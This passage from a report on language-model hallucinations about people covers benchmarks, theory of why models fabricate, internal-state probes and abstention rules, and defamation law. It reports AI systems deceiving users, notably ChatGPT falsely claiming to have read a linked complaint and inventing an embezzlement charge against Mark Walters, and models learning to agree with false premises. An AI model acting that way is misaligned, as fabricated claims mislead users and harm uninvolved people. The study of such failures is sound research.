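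Model size helps more with identifying the entity than with getting the details right. In models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, about 55% of attempted descriptions were of the wrong thing, compared with about 12% in the larger proprietary models. The share of requested facts that a reply got wrong or left out fell less, from about 52% to 27%. Similarly, in the Karpathy case, the model placed him in the right field but named the wrong paper. But the benchmark counts an omitted fact as an error, so a reply that leaves out an unknown birthplace scores the same as one that invents one.

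The comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the percentages. When Robertson and colleagues checked their program against nine student judges, the judges rejected about a third of the descriptions that the program had accepted at the researchers' preferred setting. The entities also include businesses, paintings and many other things, and there are no separate figures for people.

### PersonQA and broader tests

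PersonQA, a test built by OpenAI, asks only about people. Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026), which relays a social media post, gives hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI released these models in 2024 and 2025, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show that a newer model can fabricate more than an older one. Because PersonQA uses public figures, the results may not carry over to private people.

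Broader tests cover later models. AA-Omniscience asks 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, and defines its hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly wrong} + \text{declined}}$$

*OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports hallucination rates from spring 2026 of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is roughly how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer. The formula leaves out correct answers, so the figure for GPT-5.5 doesn't mean that 86% of its answers were wrong. For example, if a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 34 wrong, and declines six, its hallucination rate is 34/40, or 85%, although only 36% of the answers it gave were wrong.

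Errors are much rarer on everyday requests. According to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and found incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases and at least one major error in about 5.8% of responses. These results are compatible with the AA-Omniscience rate because most everyday prompts are about things the model knows. The AA-Omniscience rate is more relevant to someone asking about a stranger, although the test's questions aren't biographical and a model may be more careful about people than about engineering. Gemma 4 12B, for example, declined questions about people far more often than questions about cities.

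### A floor under a base model's errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers a theory of why models give such answers. One of its examples is the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author. When asked to give the date only if it knew it, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season. Three chat assistants each gave a different wrong title for his dissertation.

The theory starts with base models and compares writing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of true statements and random false ones, apart from some correction terms. For birthdays that never appeared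 in the training text, the classifier can only guess and is wrong about half the time, so nearly every date the model gives for these people will be false.

A second theorem turns this into a floor that depends on the training data. It assumes the following:

- Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, so that nothing about one person helps with another.
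- The training data consist of $N$ examples, each pairing a question with its correct answer or with "I don't know". They contain no errors.
- New questions come from the same distribution as the questions in the training data.

Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the rate of false answers and $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. The singleton rate, $sr$, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by $N$. For example, if the data contain ten birthday statements, eight about Einstein and one each about two private people, the singleton rate is 2/10. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and the share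 of those answers in the training distribution.

If the singleton rate is 20% and the training set has a million examples, a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 7.7% of birthdays wrong. The second term subtracts only 0.5%, because a birthday has 364 possible wrong answers (ignoring 29 February), and the third subtracts 11.8%. With 100 million examples the minimum rises to 18%, and with 10,000 the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum. The 20% minimum in the paper's summary is the limit for very large training sets.

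A model could memorise a fact that appears only once, such as the footballer's birthday in a single match report, so these facts are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Singletons matter because they indicate how many people are missing from the data altogether, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday statements are about people who appear only once, about a fifth of new questions will probably be about people who never appeared. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so the lower bound on errors could not be much higher.

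### Where the theorem applies

The assumption of randomness fits birthdays well but not birthplaces, because a Polish name makes Poland far more likely than Peru. One version of the earlier theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others, up to a fixed factor. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that theorem gives no minimum hallucination rate once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements it leaves out. A further assumption about the probabilities of unseen statements removes this problem.

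The theorem also gives no useful lower bound for yes-or-no questions. "Has this person ever been convicted of a crime?" has only one wrong answer, so the second term is 2 and the bound is negative. The theorem fits invented details with many possible values better, such as the date of a conviction.

The third assumption fails if developers remove private people from the training data while users keep asking about them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering the training data, partly to reduce personal information. The singleton rate of the filtered text would then underestimate how often users ask about people the model has never encountered.

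Finally, the floor depends on calibration. A base model could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then be a poor imitation of its training text. Training tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could predict text better by rescaling some of its probabilities. This is also why a recognition signal doesn't stop a base model from fabricating. In an obituary, a date usually follows the words "was born on", however obscure the person, so the base model writes a date even if its internal state marks the name as unfamiliar.

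### Why grading rewards guessing

After this first round of training, developers could teach the model to decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the field's standard tests discourage them from doing so. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point more on average than declining. If asked for the birthdays of 3,650 strangers, a model that always guesses gains about ten points and makes about 3,640 false statements without losing any points. Of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper reviews, nine grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for "I don't know".

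OpenAI's own summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates the problem with results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy alone, despite making almost three times as many errors. The last column, which is not from OpenAI, shows how penalizing errors reverses the ranking. The models were not told about a penalty, and they might have answered differently if they had been.

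The paper proposes stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and each wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 90%. *KGHaluBench* already gives some credit for declining. A model earns one point if it declines and up to three if it gives the requested facts, so it should answer only if its expected number of correct facts is greater than one.

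The grading argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives. The paper includes no experiment comparing how much otherwise identical models fabricate when trained under different grading rules. Models also behave very differently even though their developers face the same public benchmarks. In Robertson and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 declined 0.3% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49%, so developers evidently have some freedom to resist pressure from the benchmarks.

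*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes training on human ratings as another source of pressure, besides benchmarks. Raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, so a model may learn to accept a false assumption in a question, such as that an invented footballer had a career. New scoring rules for benchmarks wouldn't fix this.

### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Some researchers doubt that better incentives can solve the problem. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, blame the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and call hallucination "a defining limit" of it. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) takes the same view and relies partly on a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues. They define hallucination as any difference between a model's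 output and the true answer, and prove that no computable model can avoid it on every possible question.

That definition is too broad to settle whether models must fabricate. If the true answer is a date, it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination because the two differ, even though "I don't know" is the right reply to a question about a stranger. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a simple counterexample to the claim that models must fabricate. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers never states a falsehood if it says "I don't know" to everything else. It would be a very limited assistant, so there may still be a trade-off between usefulness and fabrication. But Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are both transformers, and one described the wrong thing roughly twice as often as the other, so their shared architecture can't be what determines how often a model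 fabricates. Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves suggest designs that can withhold an answer.

Search doesn't remove the problem, since a model that finds nothing useful can still guess, and right-or-wrong grading still rewards it for doing so.

### Three causes of the same wrong answer

A model could give the same wrong birth date for the lower-league footballer for any of three reasons. It may have treated his name as that of a well-known player. It may have recognised him correctly from a few match reports but had no date to recall. Or its internal state may have marked the name as unfamiliar, but it answered anyway because its training had favoured guessing.

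Robertson and colleagues interpret wrong descriptions as a failure to recognise the entity and wrong facts as a lack of deeper knowledge, but the replies alone can't establish this. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* found that Gemma 2 2B can distinguish invented things from real ones internally and still fabricate answers about most of the invented ones. Refusals are also ambiguous, because when Claude Sonnet 4 declines half the questions, it may be detecting unfamiliar names or just being cautious about this kind of request.

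Some tests of output can narrow down the cause. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which suggests that it had none stored but doesn't show whether it recognised his name. Changing the stated penalty for errors is more informative. If a model gives a date when wrong answers lose no points and declines when they lose nine, it had some indication that the date was doubtful and was guessing. If it gives the date either way, it may have missed the gap in its knowledge, or detected it and ignored the penalty. Distinguishing these two cases requires measuring the model's internal state on the same question. Asking the model whether it knows the person is unreliable, since Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

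## Detectors and abstention rules built on internal signals

A company that runs its own model can read the model's internal state on every request. It could attach a detector that uses this state to estimate how likely an answer is to be false, and add a rule for what the product does when the estimate is high. The detector can run before, during, or after the model's answer.

### Before, during and after the answer

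A detector can check the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model answers. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) calls this the "to-be-generated" setting. Brzezinka's familiarity probe and Nguyen and colleagues' abstention policy both work at this point. The check adds almost no computation, because the model has to process the question anyway, and it can stop a false sentence before the model writes it. But it gives a whole biography a single score, before the model has chosen any of the details. It will tend to pass a familiar name even if the model lacks the requested fact, as in the Karpathy case.

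A check that runs during the answer scores each token as the model writes it, so it can flag a date of birth without flagging the birthplace. It needs little computing power, but training it requires thousands of answers with the false details marked. It can only flag words the model has already produced, so a product has to delay the text briefly if it wants to keep readers from seeing flagged words.

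The usual way to check an answer after it has been generated is to ask the same question several times and compare the replies. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) describes an early version, SelfCheckGPT, which assumes that replies will agree when the model has learned a fact and vary when it is making one up. It would have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and it works on models whose parameters are private. But it scores whole sentences, so it doesn't show which part of a sentence is wrong, and every extra reply takes as much computation as the first. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that it also misses errors that repeat. If a model has confused the lower-league footballer with a better-known namesake, it may give the same wrong birthplace ten times.

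Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is the best-known measure of this kind. It sorts the replies into groups with the same meaning, so that "born in Łódź" and "Łódź is his birthplace" count as one answer, and then computes

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of replies in group $c$. If ten replies all name Łódź, the entropy is 0. If four name Łódź, three Lublin and three Radom, it is 1.09, and if all ten differ it is 2.30. A high value means that the model has no settled answer.

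A product could also check each claim against the web once the answer is complete. This catches errors the model makes consistently, but one sentence can contain dozens of claims, each of which takes several searches. Probes need far fewer resources. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* reports that a probe on a single answer performs about as well as methods that need many answers, with up to 100 times less computation. The paper covers models with up to 405 billion parameters.

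### A probe that scores every token

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of a detector that runs while the model writes its answer. The researchers wanted it to work on long answers, which mix true and false details. They asked five open chat models for detailed answers about medicine, law, history, science and well-known people. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then picked out the names, dates, places, quantities and citations in each answer and labelled them supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in the training data.

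The basic detector is a linear probe. For each token $i$ it computes

$$p_i = \sigma(w^{\top} h_i + b)$$

where $h_i$ is the model's internal state at that token, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model, much later than the middle layers where Ferrando and colleagues found the best recognition features. A detail's score is the highest score of any token in it.

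Training needs some care, because a marked detail is often longer than the actual mistake. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} \alpha_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is $-\ln p$ if the label $y$ is 1, meaning false, and $-\ln(1-p)$ if $y$ is 0. The first sum covers every token, with a weight $\alpha_i$ of 10 inside a marked detail and 1 elsewhere. The second sum, the span-max loss, uses only the highest-scoring token in each marked detail $s$.

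Suppose the probe gives "born" a score of 0.05 and "02" a score of 0.9. The first sum penalises the probe by 3.0 (before weighting) for its low score on "born", although nothing is wrong with that word. The span-max loss uses only the 0.9 and is about 0.1. If the detail is true, the same rule requires every token in it to score low. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns first from every token and later mainly from the most informative ones.

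Obeso and colleagues also trained adapted probes, which use a technique called LoRA to add small trainable matrices to the model's layers. These matrices change the model's internal states to make errors easier to detect. But in Llama 3.1 8B, adaptation without a safeguard lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalizing changes to the model's word probabilities prevented this loss, and the AUROC was still higher than the linear probe's (0.89 versus 0.85).

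The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact contains long factual answers, HealthBench contains long medical answers, TriviaQA contains short trivia answers, and MATH contains solutions to mathematics problems. The last column shows the share of errors that the adapted probe catches when it wrongly flags 10% of correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe | Errors caught at 10% false alarms |
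|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

Semantic entropy does worst on long answers, perhaps because varied continuations don't always mean that a model is unsure. A sentence that starts "He was born in" can continue with a town or a year, and both can be true. The TriviaQA scores are somewhat inflated for all the methods because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or in none. Asking the model whether one of its sentences contained a hallucination gave AUROCs of 0.81–0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58–0.68 on long answers.

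These tests include few people like the footballer. The biography questions are about notable people, and the researchers dropped responses in which the model explicitly declined to answer. They used landmark court cases because models often declined to discuss less famous ones.

### Errors in the labels

Obeso and colleagues checked the labels by planting 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged details as false. Every error it missed was in a detail it had not picked out to label. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a separate sample of 50.

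The share of "false" labels that are wrong depends on how many details are actually false. Suppose 200 of 1,000 details are false. At the rates above, the system would label 161 of the false details and 126 of the true ones as false, so 44% of its "false" labels would be wrong. If half the details were false, that share would fall to 16%. The actual proportion of false details in the training data is unknown, and Obeso and colleagues expect naturally occurring errors to be harder to label than planted ones.

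The same system labelled the test answers, so the AUROC of 0.90 measures agreement with Claude's labels, not directly with the truth. Because of labelling errors, even a perfect detector would score below 1.0. Relabelling 224 answers with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, raised the AUROC by only about 0.01, so the result doesn't depend much on which Claude model did the labelling, though both could make the same mistakes.

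The labels have a more specific bias for obscure people, because Obeso and colleagues counted a detail as false if Claude couldn't verify it. If the footballer was born in Radom but no web page gives his birthplace, "Radom" would count as a hallucination. A probe trained on such labels may partly learn to detect obscurity. That may even be useful in a product meant to avoid unsupported claims about private people, but the product would also withhold some true details.

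Many false claims also contain no false name or date. Obeso and colleagues give the example of a treaty that the US Senate supposedly never ratified because of opposition from Senator Henry Jackson. Jackson and the Senate are both real, so the error would lie in the connection between them. The labelling system sometimes marks the whole phrase in such cases, but the method doesn't target them. This is a serious gap for accusations, because a false one such as "the footballer took bribes in Radom" can combine a real person, offence and town.

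### Reading one model's text with another model

Probes trained on one model also work on text written by other models. When Obeso and colleagues ran each model's answers through the other four, the probes' AUROC was typically only 0.02–0.04 lower than on text from their own model. Probes on larger models did better, and text from smaller models was easier to check.

When a model reads an answer it didn't generate, its internal state contains no trace of the answer being invented, so the probe can't depend entirely on such a trace. The probe probably measures in part whether a detail fits what the reading model has learned. A larger model has learned more, which would explain why its probes do better.

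Outsiders could also use an open model to check a chatbot whose parameters are private. *Grounding Probes* (2026) takes a similar approach to answers that are supposed to rest on a supplied document, and finds that detection doesn't require the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. It doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost without them. The second model also has to process the whole text, which offsets some of the computation a probe saves.

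### Stopping the model in mid-answer

Obeso and colleagues used their adapted probes to decide when a model should abstain on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. If any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped the model and replaced its reply with an abstention. With a threshold of 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, and the share of its attempts that were correct rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. The table converts the published rates for all five models into answers per 100 questions.

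| Model | Right, without probe | Wrong, without probe | Right, with probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 55 | 10 | 9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5 | 24 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 54 | 2 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 75 | 1 | 10 |

In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe removed about 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. About half of the remaining answers were wrong, and in Qwen nearly nine in ten of them were. SimpleQA is a hard test for these models, so the losses on everyday questions could be smaller. Obeso and colleagues still conclude that the detector isn't reliable enough for production.

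### Newer detectors and abstention rules

Later work has tried to improve the detector, avoid using internal signals, or train models to decide when to abstain. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, trained on the labels that Obeso and colleagues had published. The AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on LongFact answers from Qwen2.5-7B, but the linear probe scored slightly higher on HealthBench (0.96 against 0.95).

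At least one column of those results is probably wrong, because the paper gives identical figures for accuracy and AUROC in every row. Its AUROCs also aren't comparable with those from Obeso and colleagues, because they are calculated per token, whereas Obeso and colleagues scored whole details. In one test the neural probe had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 8% of the false tokens, compared with 58% for the linear probe. This can happen when a detector ranks tokens well but its threshold is in the wrong place.

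Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that reads only a model's output. It computes a support deficit

$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

and abstains if $S$ exceeds 0.55. Here $A$ is the agreement among three replies, $P$ is how similar the reply stays when the question is reworded, and $C$ is the share of the reply's words that appear in the supplied text. Hintsanen also tried an instruction to abstain when evidence is lacking, and a composite that abstains if either the instruction or the gate calls for it.

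The test used 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the gate alone let through unsupported answers to seven of the ten questions where two supplied sources contradicted each other. The models consistently relied on one source, so their replies looked consistent and well supported. A web search for a common name could cause the same problem by returning pages about two different people.

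The composite reduced unsupported answers to between 0% and 4% of all questions, and made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini decline one of the ten answerable questions. But the instruction alone gave the same results in those two models. The gate helped only GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose unsupported answers fell from 6% to 4%. In a separate test with no supplied text, the gate blocked 98–100% of replies. Hintsanen counted every block as correct, whether or not the blocked reply was true, so the test can't show whether the gate separates facts from fabrications.

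Terven and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to compare two ways of learning when to abstain. A correct answer earns $1-\tau$ points, a wrong one loses $\tau$, and an abstention scores zero, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold $\tau$. The scoring rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* leads to the same condition.

One approach trained the model itself through reinforcement learning, which rewards some of its replies over others. Terven and colleagues compared changes to this training, but none brought a reliable gain. This may be partly because the training compares several replies to the same question. If they all attempt an answer, a higher $\tau$ lowers every reply's score by the same amount, so the comparison gives the model no reason to abstain.

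The other approach left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector, an adapted copy of the model that reads a question and a finished answer and estimates whether the answer is right. The baseline was the original model's estimate, adjusted to match its actual accuracy on 500 questions. On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, the system gave about 26 right answers instead of 16, but still gave between four and five wrong ones.

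On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, the selector beat the baseline overall but scored worse than a system that always abstains. At $\tau = 0.85$, no more than about 15% of the released answers should have been wrong, but 34% were. The true error rate is probably lower, because the automatic grading rejected some correct answers. Even so, the selector's confidence evidently didn't carry over fully to the new questions. A detector tuned on famous people could have the same problem with obscure ones.

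### Why most flags can be wrong

Even if a detector's error rates stay the same, the value of a flag depends on which people users ask about. The table illustrates this with 1,000 requests about people and a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of unknown people and wrongly flags 10% of known ones. These rates don't come from any study.

| | 200 requests about unknown people | 20 requests about unknown people |
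|---|---|---|
| Unknown people flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Known people flagged | 80 | 98 |
| All flags | 240 | 114 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 14% |
| Unknown people missed | 40 | 4 |

The detector has the same AUROC in both columns. If one request in five concerns an unknown person, two thirds of the flags are right. If only one in fifty does, 98 of the 114 flags are wrong, because most requests concern people the model knows. For half the flags to be right in that case, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 1.6% of known people while still catching 80% of unknown ones.

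There seems to be no published data on what share of chatbot requests about people concern unknown people. The share probably varies a lot between products, since a tool for checking tenants or job applicants would receive far more questions about private people than a homework assistant. Developers would have to measure the share in their own traffic and choose a threshold for each product. Test sets with equal numbers of famous and invented names make flags look much more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

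### What to do with a flag

Declining the whole request is the simplest response, but it turns away the most users unnecessarily. In the second column of the table, a product that declined every flagged request would turn away 98 people asking about known entities in order to protect 16 unknown entities. Declining is easier to justify where unknown people are common or the product has no way to check.

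Wrong flags do much less harm if the product responds to them by looking the person up. In the same column, it would run 114 searches, and the 98 unnecessary ones would take some time and money but wouldn't deprive users of answers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement for detecting requests that could help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe handles the cases that are clear either way and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Together they made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. A product that answers questions about people could similarly search for half-familiar names. But the search may find nothing, or pages about a namesake, so the product still needs a rule for declining afterwards.

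Dropping only the doubtful details keeps the rest of the answer, but a check on the name can't identify which details are doubtful. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used one probe to find factual details in answers by Gemma 3 12B and another to estimate whether each detail was false. When the second probe flagged a detail, the model maintained, retracted or corrected it. Further probes scored these responses, and the researchers trained the model to produce responses that scored well. In use, the system generated 32 possible responses to each flag and selected the one with the highest score.

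The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. About 35 percentage points of that reduction came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which kept later sentences from building on earlier mistakes. About 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer mistakes on its own. A developer would therefore have to keep the probes running to get most of the benefit.

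Goodfire, the company behind the study, suggests three possible reasons why a model needs a probe to make use of information already in its internal state. The model may fail to identify whether a task calls for facts or fiction, its training may have rewarded confident answers, or its checking of facts may be poorly connected to its output. The third explanation fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that signals for abstaining are often too weak to change the outcome.

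Retracting a detail is safer than correcting it when the subject is obscure. If the model has no birthplace stored for a footballer, its correction is likely to be another guess. But a retraction comes too late if the reader has already seen the claim, so the product would have to check an accusation before displaying it.

Withholding only accusations would preserve more ordinary information than the other rules. The product would need a second classifier to identify claims about crimes, misconduct or other damaging matters, and would apply a strict test only to those claims. None of the detectors described here does this. Because the classifier would use the meaning of the whole sentence, it could partly make up for the weakness of token-level probes at detecting false connections between real things. However, this approach would leave in errors such as wrong birthplaces, and the classifier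 could miss an accusation phrased as a hint.

### Choosing a threshold by the harm of a mistake

A birthplace and an accusation need different thresholds because the costs of being wrong differ. Suppose that showing a true detail brings a benefit $b$ and showing a false one does harm $c$. If the detail has a probability $p$ of being true, showing it is worthwhile on average when $pb > (1-p)c$, or

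$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

The right-hand side corresponds to $\tau$ in Terven and colleagues' scoring rule. If a wrong birthplace does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the product should show a birthplace only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold should be 99%. These ratios are illustrative, and people have to choose the real ones on ethical grounds because a probe can't supply them.

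The accusation deserves the higher ratio because a false one harms somebody who took no part in the conversation and may never learn of it, and so may never get the chance to correct it. That person can lose a job or a tenancy. A wrong birthplace mostly inconveniences the person who asked, who can check it elsewhere. If the model withholds a true accusation, the user usually just has to search for the information.

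The same reasoning makes wrong flags more acceptable for accusations. Even if only 14% of flagged accusations were false, it might be reasonable to withhold them all until a search confirmed them, though equally weak evidence would not justify declining to give a birthplace.

A strict rule can still block accusations that are true and important. A voter who asks about a politician's conviction should get an answer. The benefit $b$ is larger in such cases, and a reliable page about the case is easier to find. A sensible rule would therefore require a source that supports the accusation about that particular person, not just a high familiarity score.

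Strict thresholds are also hard to verify. If developers promise that 99% of the accusations their product shows are true, a sample of 100 should contain about one error, so they would need to check many hundreds of cases to measure the error rate with any precision. They can't just set an existing detector to 99%, because its scores are not reliable probabilities for new kinds of questions, as the NQ-Open result shows. A very high threshold can also block nearly every answer. At $\tau = 0.85$, Terven and colleagues' baseline released only two of 2,000 TriviaQA answers.

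### Use in commercial chatbots

As of December 2026, no company appears to have said publicly that its chatbot uses a detector built on internal signals to stop false claims about people. The closest public case is Google's, where Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. Those probes are meant to detect cyberattack requests, not factual errors.

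The Gemini case shows that a large company can run probes on a commercial chatbot at an acceptable cost, but not that probes for false claims would be accurate enough. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so a detector tested on single questions might fail in a long conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) says that several problems, including the overhead of scoring every token, still keep even misuse probes from being widely adopted.

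vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* presents HaluGate, an open-source detector for production use that checks whether the data returned by a search or other tool support the claims in a model's answer. It can help when a model misreads a page about the footballer, but it doesn't test whether the model recognizes his name.

Companies may use detectors without announcing them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on hallucinations in cases that users flagged, but readers can't tell from tests of a model's answers whether a detector was involved. A chatbot can also decline questions about people it doesn't recognize without any added detector, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked about Michael Batkin.

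## Court and regulator records on false claims about people

Court and regulator files cover accusations against real people in chatbot answers and search summaries. The files often preserve the exact words and the date, and sometimes the whole exchange. Tests with invented names and trivia questions harm nobody, but they can measure how often a model fabricates.

Court and regulator records are a poor guide to how common false accusations by language models are. The Volokh Conspiracy's legal blog post *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts nine US lawsuits over allegedly defamatory AI output up to June 2026. People sue only if they hear about the claim and can afford a lawyer, so nine lawsuits could result from a few hundred false accusations or from millions. The records described here also contain no measurements of a model's internal state. At best, they establish what a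 model wrote, who read it, and what a court concluded about it.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is the legal wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. The rules differ between US states, but a plaintiff generally has to prove four things:

1. The defendant made a false statement of fact about the plaintiff. A reasonable reader must be able to take it as a description of real events, so obvious satire doesn't count.
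2. The defendant "published" it, which in law only means communicating it to at least one other person.
3. The defendant was at fault.
4. The statement caused harm. Some states relax this requirement for certain serious accusations. Delaware does, and Tennessee doesn't.

The degree of fault a plaintiff has to prove depends on whether they are a private person or a public figure. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to show actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not that the defendant acted out of spite. The US Supreme Court set this standard in 1964, in *New York Times v. Sullivan*.

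A person can be a public figure in general or only in connection with one controversy. Courts justify the stricter test for public figures partly by saying that public figures can reply through the media. An American equivalent of the lower-league footballer would probably count as a private person in a dispute over an invented conviction, so negligence would probably be enough to establish fault.

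Actual malice is awkward to apply to a chatbot because it depends on what someone believed at the time of publication. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to show that the particular people responsible for the statement had the required state of mind. But a chatbot writes its answer in seconds, and usually no employee sees it before the user does.

What a ruling establishes also depends on the stage of the case. When a defendant asks for dismissal at the outset, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. If the case continues, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses in a phase called discovery. The defendant can then ask for summary judgment, and the judge decides whether the evidence leaves anything for a jury to resolve. Among the US cases described here, only *Walters v. OpenAI* has reached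 a ruling on evidence.

### An invented embezzlement claim

Mark Walters hosts two American radio shows about gun rights. In May 2023, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, had accused Walters of embezzling its money. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the resulting lawsuit as apparently the first over a chatbot's defamatory output.

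The journalist, Frederick Riehl, sat on the foundation's board and had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. The foundation had just sued the attorney general of Washington State, and Riehl wanted a summary of its complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the exchange from the chat logs. The brief argues OpenAI's side, but it quotes the logs and Riehl's sworn testimony.

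1. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which correctly summarised them as claims against the attorney general.
2. In a new chat, he gave ChatGPT only a link to the complaint and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents.
3. He entered the link again without any other text. ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described a case about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, whom it did not name.
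4. He asked whether it could read the document and entered the link once more. ChatGPT answered yes, and this time it named the defendant as Mark Walters.
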